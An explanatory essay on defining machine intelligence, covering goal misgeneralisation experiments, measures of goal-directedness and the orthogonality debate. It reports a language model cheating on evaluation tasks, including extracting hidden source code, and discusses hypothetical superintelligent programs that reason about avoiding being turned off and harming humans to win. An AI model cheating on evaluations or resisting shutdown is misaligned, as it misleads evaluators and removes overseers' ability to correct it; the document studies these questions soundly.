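None of the three estimates measures ability alone. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the lowest figure partly reflects the model's tendency to cheat. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often the model cheats. But extracting hidden source code also takes skill, and someone worried about what the model could do to a company's computers would want to count it.

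METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and from the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. (OpenAI had to review and approve the post before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.) These other scores are evidence of the model's general level, but McCarthy's phrase "the ability to achieve goals in the world" fits all three time horizons equally well.

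### Goal misgeneralisation

Thursday's mistake, when the robot took the coffee to the window, has a different cause. The sensor had moved with the woman, and the robot would have earned its point by following her. It went to the wrong place because desk 41 had always been the desk by the window during training, so the robot had never had to distinguish the two goals.

This is goal misgeneralisation, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When they then put the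 coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

The agent jumped over obstacles as well as before, but it used this skill to go to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the "intended objective", because in CoinRun the reward for the coin was what they wanted the agent to pursue. They call the goal that the agent appears to optimise the "behavioral objective". In the terms used here, the intended and rewarded goals agreed, and the pursued goal differed from both. This differs from specification gaming because the CoinRun agent's score fell once the coin moved, whereas the boat in CoastRunners earned a very high score for its unwanted behaviour.

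More varied training helps an agent learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that training with coins spread across the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But to vary the training in the right way, someone must notice which goals would lead to the same behavior during training, and most real tasks have many such goals.

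Success at a goal doesn't show that an agent is pursuing it. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a standard agent, trained with the coin always on the right, still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent trained for comparison got it in 55.50%. A coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent may collect it by accident. The standard agent's small advantage could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) examined a CoinRun agent's internal state and found signs that it does not represent the coin at all. If so, it would be misleading to say that the agent knows about the coin and prefers the wall at the end of the level.

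Sometimes whether an agent's behaviour is a mistake depends only on what its designer intended. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The agent misgeneralised if the designer wanted it to reach lines, but did well if the goal was to reach yellow things. Nothing in the training could show which goal the designer meant.

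Another result resembles these experiments, although the researchers don't present it as goal misgeneralisation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, to find its way across a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took it off the best route, 75% were towards the key.

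Fetching the key was an instrumental goal in the version with a door, but the model sometimes still approached the key when there was no door and the key was not needed. The evidence is limited, because nobody trained the model on this task and why it approached the key is unknown. It reached the goal square in 98.9% of the runs without a door, so the key usually did little to hinder it. Still, an evaluator who checked only whether the model reached the square would miss the detour.

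Langosco and colleagues argue that misgeneralised goals may be more dangerous than plain incompetence, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes. This is a reason not to build the intended goal into a definition of intelligence. If intelligence were measured only by how well an agent achieved what people intended, the CoinRun agent that runs skilfully past the coin would score no better than one that falls into the first pit. A definition based on the pursued goal can distinguish the two, which is the difference a safety engineer most needs to know about.

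### How to tell what a system's goal is

Referring to the pursued goal creates a new problem, because nobody can read that goal off a form or a reward function, so someone has to attribute it to the system. Sutton's answer is that having a goal depends on an observer's stance, an idea that comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Sutton applies it in a 2016 essay, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton - The Definition of Intelligence*. For Sutton, a goal-seeking system is one that people can understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. The useful stance can differ between observers of the same thermostat, since a technician who has to repair it does better to think about its mechanism than about its goal.

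Several researchers have tried to make this idea precise. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat a goal as a hypothesis about behaviour and measure how much better it predicts what a system does than random guessing would. Their example is a mouse that sees cheese either to its left or to its right and then moves one way or the other. They model the mouse's behaviour at every level of success in getting the cheese, from always missing it, through random moves, to always reaching it, and pick the level that fits best. The score is then

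goal-directedness = E[log P(move | the mouse seeks cheese)] − log(1/2),

where E is the average over the mouse's actual moves, and 1/2 is the probability that a random guess assigns to each move. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time gets 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5, which is −0.50 + 0.69, or 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random gets 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

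Agents score lower on the measure when the goal is easy to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region in a small grid world, agents that behaved optimally received lower scores for that goal. If many ways of behaving lead to success, success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at the goal. For the same reason, collecting 59% of the coins is weak evidence that an agent was aiming for them.

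Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a simpler test of whether a system's behaviour is close to the best possible for many reward functions that reward only a few states. Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path through a grid, that it sought a particular square or that it followed a rule with no goal. They found a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was goal-seeking if it went to where the goal had been in training, but only 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and moved at random when started elsewhere. Such tests can separate a wrong goal from a lack of competence, at least in very small worlds.

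How goal-directed a system appears depends on which goals the observer considers. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system whose behaviour involves no chance looks perfectly goal-directed if its goal is taken to be doing exactly what it does. An observer could say that the CoastRunners boat had the goal of making exactly the turns it made, or that a stone has the goal of lying where it lies. If the observer may choose any goal that fits, every system achieves its goals perfectly, and "intelligent to the extent that it achieves its goals" no longer distinguishes intelligent systems from others. However, an observer who never thinks of the right goal may mistake skilful behaviour for noise.

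A system may also have no single goal. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose its moves and another that estimated how much reward was still to come. In training, both fitted the goal of reaching the wall where the coin lay. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The estimates were highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall, but in all 114 cases the agent went through it and kept moving right. The estimates suggest the goal of being at the wall, while the moves suggest the goal of moving right, so there may be no good answer to which was the agent's goal.

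For language models, the prompt offers an obvious candidate for the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether models fully use their abilities to achieve the goal stated there. Their measure compares what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

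Suppose the task is to build the highest possible tower from two of several blocks, and choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. If a model builds a 17 cm tower but could have built an 18 cm one, its GD is 2/3. To estimate what a model could have built, the researchers tested its skills separately. For instance, they asked it only to find the height of a block by taking repeated measurements that each contained some error.

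Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the blocks' heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because it distinguishes lack of effort from lack of ability, which a simple success rate can't do.

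Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Training may also have rewarded the models for short answers or for finishing quickly, and these goals conflict with measuring a block ten times. A model that seems to put little effort into the stated goal could therefore be pursuing a rewarded one effectively, and would score higher if measured on that goal.

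Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by observing behaviour or by looking for goals in a system's internal states. Arghal and colleagues are more hopeful about combining the two methods. They recovered a rough map of the grid, including the goal's location, from inside the model. But they had told the model where to go, so they knew which goal to look for, and they also say there is no established method for attributing goals reliably.

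Goal-based definitions can still be useful. People attribute goals to one another on imperfect evidence all the time, and many of these attributions are hard to dispute. Describing the CoinRun agent as running to the right predicts its behaviour far better than describing it as seeking the coin. But whether a machine "achieves its goals" depends on an earlier judgement about what those goals are, so two careful observers could rate the same machine differently. Legg and Hutter avoid this by fixing the goal from outside, but their definition therefore measures only how well an agent takes up goals it is given. Russell's proposal also fixes the goal from outside, by referring to human objectives. A definition that doesn't fix the goal from outside should at least specify whether "goal" means the intended, stated, rewarded or pursued goal.

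### Intended goals can be bad

Suppose all four goals coincide. A fraudster wants to collect money from companies that owe him nothing. He tells a program to send them convincing false invoices, trains it on the replies, and rewards it for each payment. The program pursues exactly the goal he intended, and the companies pay. There is no loophole or misgeneralisation, and a closer match between its goal and his would only help him. MacDermott and colleagues note that bad actors can already optimise systems to pursue harmful goals.

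A program could be better for failing to carry out the fraud. Everitt and colleagues observe that many ethical principles require people to be only partly goal-directed, because the end doesn't justify every means. Their example is that "it's good to make money, but not by fraud". If the fraudster had asked only for money, a program that could have made more through fraud but refrained would score lower on their measure of goal-directedness.

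Whether a goal is intended and whether it is good are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations occur.

| | Good goal | Bad goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | The robot brings the coffee that someone ordered. | The fraudster's program sends the false invoices he asked for. |
| **Unintended** | A technician mistypes a desk number, and the robot brings a coffee to a colleague who is glad to have it. | A language model sets out to obtain a test's hidden answers instead of solving the problem. |

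A program can pursue an intended goal through an unexpected action. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised human experts and proved pivotal to the game. Krakovna and colleagues use it as an example of a desirable novel solution. AlphaGo's makers didn't foresee the move, but they intended the program to win, so the goal was intended, as with the ordered coffee.

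If a definition replaced "its goals" with "the goals people intend", it would exclude both unintended cases, including the welcome one, but still count the fraudster's program as a success. The phrase "human-defined objectives", which appears in some legal definitions, would also cover that program, since a human defined its objective. Excluding the program would require judging the goal itself or the harm to the companies that paid.

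## Whether intelligence requires good goals

A definition could exclude the fraudster's program by counting a machine as intelligent only if its goals are good. This requirement would be redundant if high intelligence always led to good goals. If it doesn't, people have to decide what to call a very capable machine that pursues something bad or pointless.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that such machines are possible. He called intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. His examples of goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and making as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser, a machine with no other final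 goal, has become the standard example in this debate.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, which includes prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A search for the best plan works the same way whatever the goal. With a few numbers changed, the planner that takes the coffee robot to desk 41 could direct it to pour the coffee over a keyboard at another desk.

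The thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom doesn't claim it would be easy to give a machine any chosen goal, though he thinks a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than human-like values. He also allows exceptions, since a very simple machine may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

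Bostrom compares his thesis with David Hume's theory of motivation, which holds that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. Someone who believes that a colleague is thirsty will fetch her a coffee only if he wants to help her, or wants something that helping her would bring. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything there is to know about ethics without changing how it acts.

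However, Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have desires strong enough to override any motivation from its moral beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or it might work so differently from a person that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also considers a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about pain normally, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan perfectly well around it, for instance by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays. Bostrom states his thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers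 use "rationality" for something that includes having sensible ends.

The choice makes the thesis easier to defend, but the thesis then doesn't contradict Wright and Sparks, who hold that a machine is really intelligent only if it does what there is good reason to do. They can accept that a superb planner might aim to make paperclips and still refuse to call it intelligent.

### Armstrong's defence of the thesis

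In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a restricted version of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is not too complex and does not refer to their own intelligence. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of becoming much less efficient. Others are too complicated to use, and an agent that needed twenty years each time it checked what its goal was could not function.

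In theory, AIXI shows that intelligence doesn't require good goals, because it maximises whatever reward it receives. But AIXI would need an impossible amount of computing power. Armstrong therefore imagines an agent with unlimited resources and some goal, such as making paperclips. The agent tries to design a machine that could run in the real world and pursue the same goal. Although the agent itself can't exist, such a machine can exist if the agent could succeed in designing it.

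Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that, for some goal, this designer would always fail to build the machine, and so would a human society with a strong motive, huge resources and a million years to work on it. Armstrong treats societies as agents too, so a critic must also say that the society could not effectively pursue the goal itself. He thinks this contradicts everything we know about human nature, since people will work hard at almost anything if someone pays or threatens them enough.

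Another of his arguments involves an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about what would happen. Someone could connect it to a much less intelligent machine that asks which action would produce the most paperclips and then takes that action. Together they would make a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. So if high intelligence rules out this goal, nobody can build an oracle, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of actions.

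These arguments make it very hard to maintain that good goals follow from capability alone. They don't establish that people could build a machine with every possible goal, and Armstrong doesn't claim they do. He finds it more plausible that superintelligent machines couldn't have some kinds of goal than that they would all end up with the same few. The arguments also don't show how often real machines will have bad goals, which depends on who builds them and how. Armstrong concludes that designers can't rely on intelligence to supply the goals they want and have to work on the goals directly.

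### Why beliefs might converge when aims do not

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why becoming more intelligent might improve a machine's beliefs without changing its aims. It divides intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is making chosen outcomes happen.

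There is an objective way to score predictions. Suppose the robot has to state the probability that the café downstairs has coffee, and the café has it eight times in ten. If the robot's score is the probability it gave to what actually happened, it does best by exaggerating. Saying 100% earns 0.8 on average, while saying 80% earns only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. But if its score is the logarithm of that probability, the honest answer wins:

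say 60%: 0.8 × log 0.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4 = −0.59

say 80%: 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

say 90%: 0.8 × log 0.9 + 0.2 × log 0.1 = −0.54.

A robot that gives a probability of 100% gets an infinitely bad score the first time the café runs out. Another advantage of the logarithm is that the total score is the same whether the robot predicts the coffee and the milk as one question or two. Since there is one good way to score predictions and only one world to predict, robots with the same information will tend to agree more as their predictions improve.

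Steering has no such score until someone chooses a goal. Two opposing generals may be equally skilled and agree about the terrain and the weather, yet seek opposite results. The same division appears in expected utility theory, where observation can correct an agent's probabilities, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not specify what its utilities should be.

As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, "Accuracy converges; steering does not." More data and computing power may correct a mistaken prediction without further effort from the designers, but they won't correct a mistaken goal. For example, a robot that has learned to leave the coffee by the window won't stop just because it gets better at predicting where the window is.

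Prediction and steering are harder to separate inside real machines. Good prediction often takes planning, as when a physicist designs an experiment and finds halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, so it isn't safe to assume that a very good predictor does no steering. The argument also treats goodness as one possible goal among many. A philosopher who believes in moral facts could reply that better minds would converge on those facts, just as they converge on whether the café has coffee. But the philosopher would also need to show that knowing what is good makes an agent pursue it, because two robots could both correctly believe that putting a laxative in a colleague's coffee is wrong even if only one of them had been built to avoid wrongdoing.

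### Müller and Cannon's charge of ambiguity

The orthogonality thesis is best known as a step in an argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning it could lead to human extinction. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises. One is that people may well build a superintelligent AI and would not be able to control it. The other is the orthogonality thesis, which implies that this AI could have a goal fatal to humans.

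Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, since Bostrom defines a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. An argument is invalid if its main term changes meaning partway through, so they check whether this one works with a single meaning.

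Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might come to think it a waste of a life. A machine that outperforms people in virtually every domain should also be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, so one can no longer assume that it would keep a pointless goal.

Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Programs such as AlphaGo already have a superhuman version of it, and they threaten nobody because they take nothing beyond the board into account. A program that set out to win by taking over the world's electricity supply would first have to represent its task as part of a wider situation. Müller and Cannon regard the ability to move between narrower and wider frames as a feature of general intelligence. An adult uses this ability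 when he lets a small child win at chess because he has decided that the point is for both of them to enjoy themselves.

Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program. Under the argument for existential risk, the program can think that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it should kill all humans because this would improve its chances. It apparently can't think that some things are more important than winning at Go, that some goals are better than others, or that stabbing people hurts them. Müller and Cannon find the line between these two groups of thoughts arbitrary. They ask why a program that can work out that its power supply is relevant would never work out that the value of its goal is relevant.

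One could avoid the difficulty by holding that no goal is better than any other, so the program has nothing to reflect on. Müller and Cannon reply that people who warn about extinction could then call it bad only by their own standards. One could also suppose that the program would see that its goal was bad but lack the motivation to change it. They think this claim needs its own defence, and that anyone who could defend it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

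They don't show that highly capable machines will have good goals, and they accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. If they are right, the fraudster's program is still possible, and so is a robot that skilfully delivers laxatives.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent machine could think about its final goal, because otherwise people could do something it can't. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goal it ended up with. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its goal, but disputes that reflection would usually change it.

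A paperclip maximiser that considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead needs a criterion for comparing the two goals. Its current goal is still to make paperclips, so it will judge each option by how many paperclips would result. It will therefore nearly always keep its current goal.

Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine captures the maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser reflects and rewrites its goal, but only because it works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips.

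Since all of this reasoning serves a goal, Häggström sees no need for a separate kind of intelligence. He thinks all intelligence can be viewed as instrumental, which would give the word the same meaning in both premises. He answers the question about the Go program's thoughts by distinguishing the ability to consider a statement from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent program could consider any statement that people can, but greater intelligence makes it harder to accept false ones, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "killing all humans has negative utility" means that it would lead to fewer wins at Go, the program is right to reject it. If it means that killing all humans would leave the world with less pleasure relative to suffering, the program may well agree and carry on, because its goal is to win at Go.

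This is a good answer to the idea that merely thinking about a bad goal must lead an agent to give it up. It's less convincing as a prediction about real machines, because it assumes that the machine has one settled goal and judges everything by it. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for that reason would never really have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal.

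No behaviour could count against this answer, because one can always describe the machine's goal afterwards so that it never changed, just as one can say that a stone has the goal of lying where it lies. Häggström himself later finds "a bit of circularity" in it. He also doubts whether people have clear final goals, and suggests that their flexibility may be a symptom of confusion more than a sign of greater intelligence. Trained machines may also lack clear final goals. The CoinRun agent whose moves fitted one goal and whose reward estimates fitted another had no obvious criterion for evaluating its goals. If a much more capable machine were like this, it would be hard to predict which goals it would have after reflection.

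Häggström then says that intelligence would reliably lead to good goals only if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three parts, and Häggström is sceptical, but he admits that his argument fails if they are all true.

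Häggström treats this as a matter of probability. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 30% chance that the tall order is true and removes the danger from superintelligent AI, and that the danger is otherwise 10%. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 10% = 7%, which is lower but still considerable. The danger might remain even if the tall order is true. If the true morality is to maximise pleasure, a machine that followed it might replace people with matter arranged to feel more pleasure per kilogram, a possibility he takes from Bostrom's later work.

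If an agent's goal can change over time, the orthogonality thesis implies that almost any goal could be the end point of those changes, while the tall order implies that there is only one. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, points out that the number of possible end points could lie in between. Designers would then have less freedom to choose a machine's goal, and they would need to give it an initial goal close enough to a good end point.

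### Mitchell and Russell on a machine that ruins the world

In a podcast episode in February 2021, Melanie Mitchell and Stuart Russell debated whether trying to build "true AI" seriously endangers humanity's existence (announced in Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021). Russell argued that it does, and Mitchell that it doesn't. According to the Computing Community Consortium, a computing research body on whose council Mitchell sat, Russell compared the builders of AI to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and family. A machine with a fixed objective, such as maximising clicks on a web page, gives no weight to anything else.

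Much of the debate was about what "intelligence" means. Mitchell argued that a machine that used up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task would lack common sense that even people have, so it would be a mistake to call it superhumanly intelligent. In her view, a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when their instructions are incomplete. Russell answered that powerful machines could plausibly pursue either beneficial or harmful goals, and that it is very hard to write down everything people care about in one objective.

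"Lacking common sense" can mean two things here. The machine may be unable to work out what the person wanted. Mitchell would then have good grounds for denying that it was superhuman in every respect. This inability might also make the machine less dangerous, since it would struggle with any plan that depended on predicting people. Alternatively, the machine may know exactly what the person wanted and have a different goal. This is the case that should worry Russell, and more common sense wouldn't help, because it's possible to understand what other people want without sharing their goals, as swindlers often do.

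Mitchell later made a stronger claim in her Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She doubted that a machine could become superintelligent without goals or values of its own, while waiting for people to insert them. "Nothing in the current science of psychology or neuroscience supports this possibility," she wrote. Because intelligence in people is closely connected with goals, values, a sense of self and a particular culture, she thought it much more likely that a generally intelligent machine's goals would have to develop through its own social and cultural upbringing.

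Experiments on goal misgeneralisation give her some support. The designers of the CoinRun agent could not simply insert the goal of reaching the coin, and the agent acquired a different goal during training. But that goal was no better than the one they had in mind. Evidence from psychology is also limited, because all humans have much the same kind of brain. Bostrom points out that human minds probably occupy a small cluster among all possible minds, so traits that occur together in people may occur separately in machines.

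Human history also shows that values can be closely connected to intelligence without being good. Armstrong lists eminent scientists whose ethics ranged from very humanitarian (Darwin) to vindictive (Newton) to evil (Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological experiments on prisoners). If Mitchell is right, a highly intelligent machine will have values that developed along with its intelligence, but someone will still have to find out what those values are.

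### Intelligence as a thick concept

Nothing so far gives much reason to expect that capability guarantees good goals, but one could still reserve the word "intelligent" for machines that have both. Some words already combine description with evaluation. Calling an act cruel, for example, both describes and condemns it. Philosophers call such concepts thick. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that intelligence is a thick concept, like health or well-being, because judging how intelligent some behaviour is always involves judging how desirable it is.

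Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that definitions of artificial general intelligence contain value judgements. OpenAI's charter defines it by performance at "most economically valuable work", which treats other work as less important. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that requires a machine to go into an average American home and make coffee. Some definitions leave out physical tasks like this, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider a value judgement because it ranks mental work above manual work. They point to a similar problem with standardised intelligence tests for people, which disability advocates have criticised for ignoring how disabled people perform in a broader social context.

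These examples show that values affect which abilities people choose to measure, but not that an intelligent agent must have good goals. Wozniak's test measures whether a robot can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Someone may think this ability is worth testing without approving of everything a robot might do there, and the robot that delivers a laxative would easily pass the test.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue separately for the further claim, by arguing against what they call the instrumentality thesis. This is the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has, and that being good at achieving goals differs in kind from being good at judging which goals are worth pursuing. They find it in the definitions of Russell and of Legg and Hutter. The instrumentality thesis is about what belongs to intelligence, so it differs from the orthogonality thesis, which is about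 which combinations of ability and goal are possible.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that intelligence could equally well include the ability to work out which goals are worthwhile. A machine with this ability could object to the goals people assign to it. If researchers leave it out of the definition, they prepare the way for machines that optimise for their designers' goals and can't question those goals. The choice therefore depends on whether people want machines that are "completely subservient" or machines that help to decide what is worth doing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take as their model a tradition, going back to the philosopher John Dewey, that regards democracy as a form of social intelligence. Citizens argue about what the common good is and change their minds, rather than only looking for the best means to satisfy fixed preferences.

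A coffee robot that can question its goals might refuse to deliver the laxative. But it might also decide that coffee is unhealthy and stop delivering it to anyone, or understand that the order is wrong and carry it out anyway. Being able to question goals doesn't ensure that a machine will reach good answers or act on them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give a reason to count more abilities as intelligence, but those abilities don't determine what a machine will do.

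The psychologist Robert Sternberg argues in *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021) that intelligence is about adapting to the world and shaping it in ways that serve the common good, and that psychologists have paid too much attention to test scores and personal success. By this standard, clever people who make the planet harder to live on are not behaving intelligently. This is sensible advice for people who share a planet, and it captures why some brilliantly executed plans are called stupid. But the standard combines two different things in one rating, so a low rating might mean that someone couldn't solve a problem, or that they solved it for themselves at everyone else's expense.

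### The case for a neutral term

Bostrom gives the main reason for separating intelligence from good goals. He wants to predict what different kinds of system would do, so he focuses on how well they reason about ways to achieve their goals. Whether their behaviour is morally justifiable also matters, but he warns that this question shouldn't make people overlook systems that fail every moral standard and are still very powerful.

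If the word "intelligent" requires good goals, a report that calls an office robot "not intelligent" is ambiguous. The robot might be unable to find the kitchen, or it might be able to find everything it needs to poison someone and be planning to do so. A safety inspector would need to lock the robot up only in the second case, so the report needs to describe ability and goals separately.

A word other than "intelligence" could serve as the neutral term. Armstrong thinks "intelligence" has too many connotations and would rather speak of efficiency, although he keeps the familiar vocabulary. He points out that it sounds plausible to claim that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous to claim that "superefficient algorithms" would all accomplish the same task. Yudkowsky and Soares ask their readers to think of AI as "artificial prediction and steering",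 and don't mind if others define intelligence differently elsewhere.

Someone who wants "intelligent" to express approval can therefore meet the inspector's needs by using "capable" to describe ability alone. People who define "intelligent" neutrally should likewise say what they measured, because they can't stop others from hearing the word as praise. For example, a company that announces a more intelligent machine may have measured only its ability to complete tasks, but many customers will think the machine is better in general.

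### Applying Carnap's criteria

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang offers a way to compare definitions that doesn't depend on anyone's favourite examples. He separates a dictionary definition, which reports how people use a word, from a working definition, which proposes how researchers should use it. He chooses a working definition using four criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1950 while trying to define probability. The definition should be similar to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for research, and simple.

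Three cases help to apply the definitions. The first is the paperclip maximiser. The second is a hypothetical chess program trained to lose, which succeeds nearly every time, even when its opponent is also trying to lose. Losing to a strong player takes no skill, but losing to an opponent who is trying to lose is difficult because the program has to force the opponent to checkmate it. The third is a skilled swindler who gains people's trust and takes their savings.

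| Case | Definition by ability to achieve goals | Definition that also requires good goals |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | Highly intelligent | Not intelligent |
| Chess program trained to lose | Very good, but only at chess | Depends on why someone wants it to lose |
| Skilled swindler | Intelligent | Not intelligent |

The swindler example favours the neutral definition on similarity, since people readily call swindlers clever despite their dishonesty. Wang also insists that a working definition must apply to ordinary human beings, many of whose goals are not especially good. He allows it to ignore some common uses of the word, including the commercial one in which "intelligent" means "better". The paperclip maximiser is the best case for the other side, because many people would call a machine stupid if it turned the world into paperclips. The chess program shows how much first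 impressions depend on assumptions about the goal. Someone who sees it lose to a beginner will think it plays badly until they learn what it was trained to do.

A definition that requires good goals is harder to make exact than a neutral one. Wang advises against defining intelligence with other vague words, such as "wisdom", unless one defines those first, and "good" is at least as hard to define. Suppose a teacher uses the chess program to encourage a nervous child, and a gambler uses it to cheat people who have bet on the game. The program may make the same moves for both, but it would count as intelligent only when the teacher uses it. The neutral definition isn't fully exact either, since someone first has to say whether the program's goal is to win or to lose. Watching it play a few more opponents would usually settle that, but no number of games would show whether the goal is good.

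How fruitful a definition is depends on its purpose. Wang wants a working definition to set a research goal and guide design decisions. A definition that requires good goals does at least give researchers a reason to care about them. But researchers can aim to build beneficial machines without changing what "intelligent" means, just as engineers aim to build safe bridges without making safety part of the meaning of "bridge". Requiring good goals would also prevent researchers from investigating whether a very intelligent machine could have terrible goals, because the answer would be no by definition. Anyone worried about such machines would have to ask the question again using another word.

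Simplicity also favours the neutral definition. Wang values simplicity because simple concepts are easier to use. A definition with two requirements is harder to use because, when a machine doesn't meet it, the verdict doesn't show which requirement the machine failed.

Wang says that such comparisons are relative and that researchers will weight the criteria differently. Someone who cares most about matching what people say about the paperclip maximiser could still prefer the definition that requires good goals. For most purposes, though, the neutral definition does better on these cases. Its main weakness is that one has to identify the goal first, but this affects the definition that requires good goals just as much, because nobody can judge whether a goal is good without knowing what it is.

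### Which disagreements are about words

One way to test whether a disagreement is merely verbal is to drop the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. Two people who disagree about whether a swindler is intelligent probably agree that he deceives people skilfully and that he shouldn't. If they do, they have no facts left to dispute.

Part of the disagreement between Mitchell and Russell is also about terminology. They could agree that a machine that used up the universe's energy on a trivial task would be immensely powerful but lack something important, and each could accept the other's choice of what to call it. But they would still disagree about whether such a machine is realistic. Mitchell's claim that intelligence can't develop apart from values is about how minds work, so its truth doesn't depend on the definition.

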